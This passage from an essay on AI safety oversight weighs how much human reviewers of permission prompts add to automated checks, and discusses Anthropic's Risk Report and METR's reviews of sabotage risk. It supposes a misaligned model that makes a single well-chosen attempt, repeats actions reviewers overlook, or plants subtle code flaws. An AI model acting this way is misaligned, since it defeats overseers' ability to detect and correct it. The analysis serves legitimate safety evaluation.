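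An automated check also tends to have the same blind spots in every session, so an attacker who finds a command that it misses can use that command against thousands of users. People differ more in what they notice. If each user had an independent 5.2% chance of rejecting the command, the chance that at least one of 60 users would reject it would be about 96%. Reviewers who add almost nothing to the safety of a single session could therefore be good at detecting the attack as a group. This works only if some users can recognise the command as dangerous and a rejection reaches someone who can fix the check.

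A company can keep its reviewers while assuming in its safety estimate that they add nothing. For permission prompts, this seems the better default until the company has measured how many of the check's misses its reviewers catch. It should separately count any blocks that reviewers can overrule, because they can reduce safety by overruling correct ones.

### What current risk assessments rely on

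Companies' broader risk assessments cover much more than permission prompts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether the company's most capable models might deliberately undermine its systems or research. It lists reviews of pull requests (proposed code changes), restricted test environments and automated classifiers among the measures that can block harm.

For most reversible threats inside the company, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them where the company monitors activity, and that staff would stop the threat after detecting at least one. This argument can hold even if reviewers are unlikely to catch any given attempt, for the same reason that 60 inattentive users can expose a bad command. It is weaker if the model repeats an action that every reviewer overlooks, or makes a single attempt at a well-chosen moment.

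Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the assessment for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess is also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they attribute this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

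If the risk is low mainly because of limited capabilities, more realistic assumptions about human reviewers would change today's estimate very little. Those assumptions will matter more as models become more capable, especially if the automated monitoring is weaker than it looks, because more harmful actions would then reach the human reviewers. Jurkovic and colleagues' review of the report is fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts of the review, but it redacted nothing.

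An earlier METR review shows how much a risk assessment can depend on problems being noticed. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The lack of incidents is good evidence against obvious disasters but weaker evidence against quiet sabotage, such as a subtle flaw in code, because no incident is recorded if reviewers don't recognise the flaw. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, and suspected that there might be more.

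Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' current safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can form their own views. Anthropic's counts from the 1,053 sessions are a good example of such evidence, because readers can use them to test assumptions that Anthropic did not consider. Similar counts for dangerous plans, and for blocks that users overruled, would replace the most speculative numbers in the calculations above.
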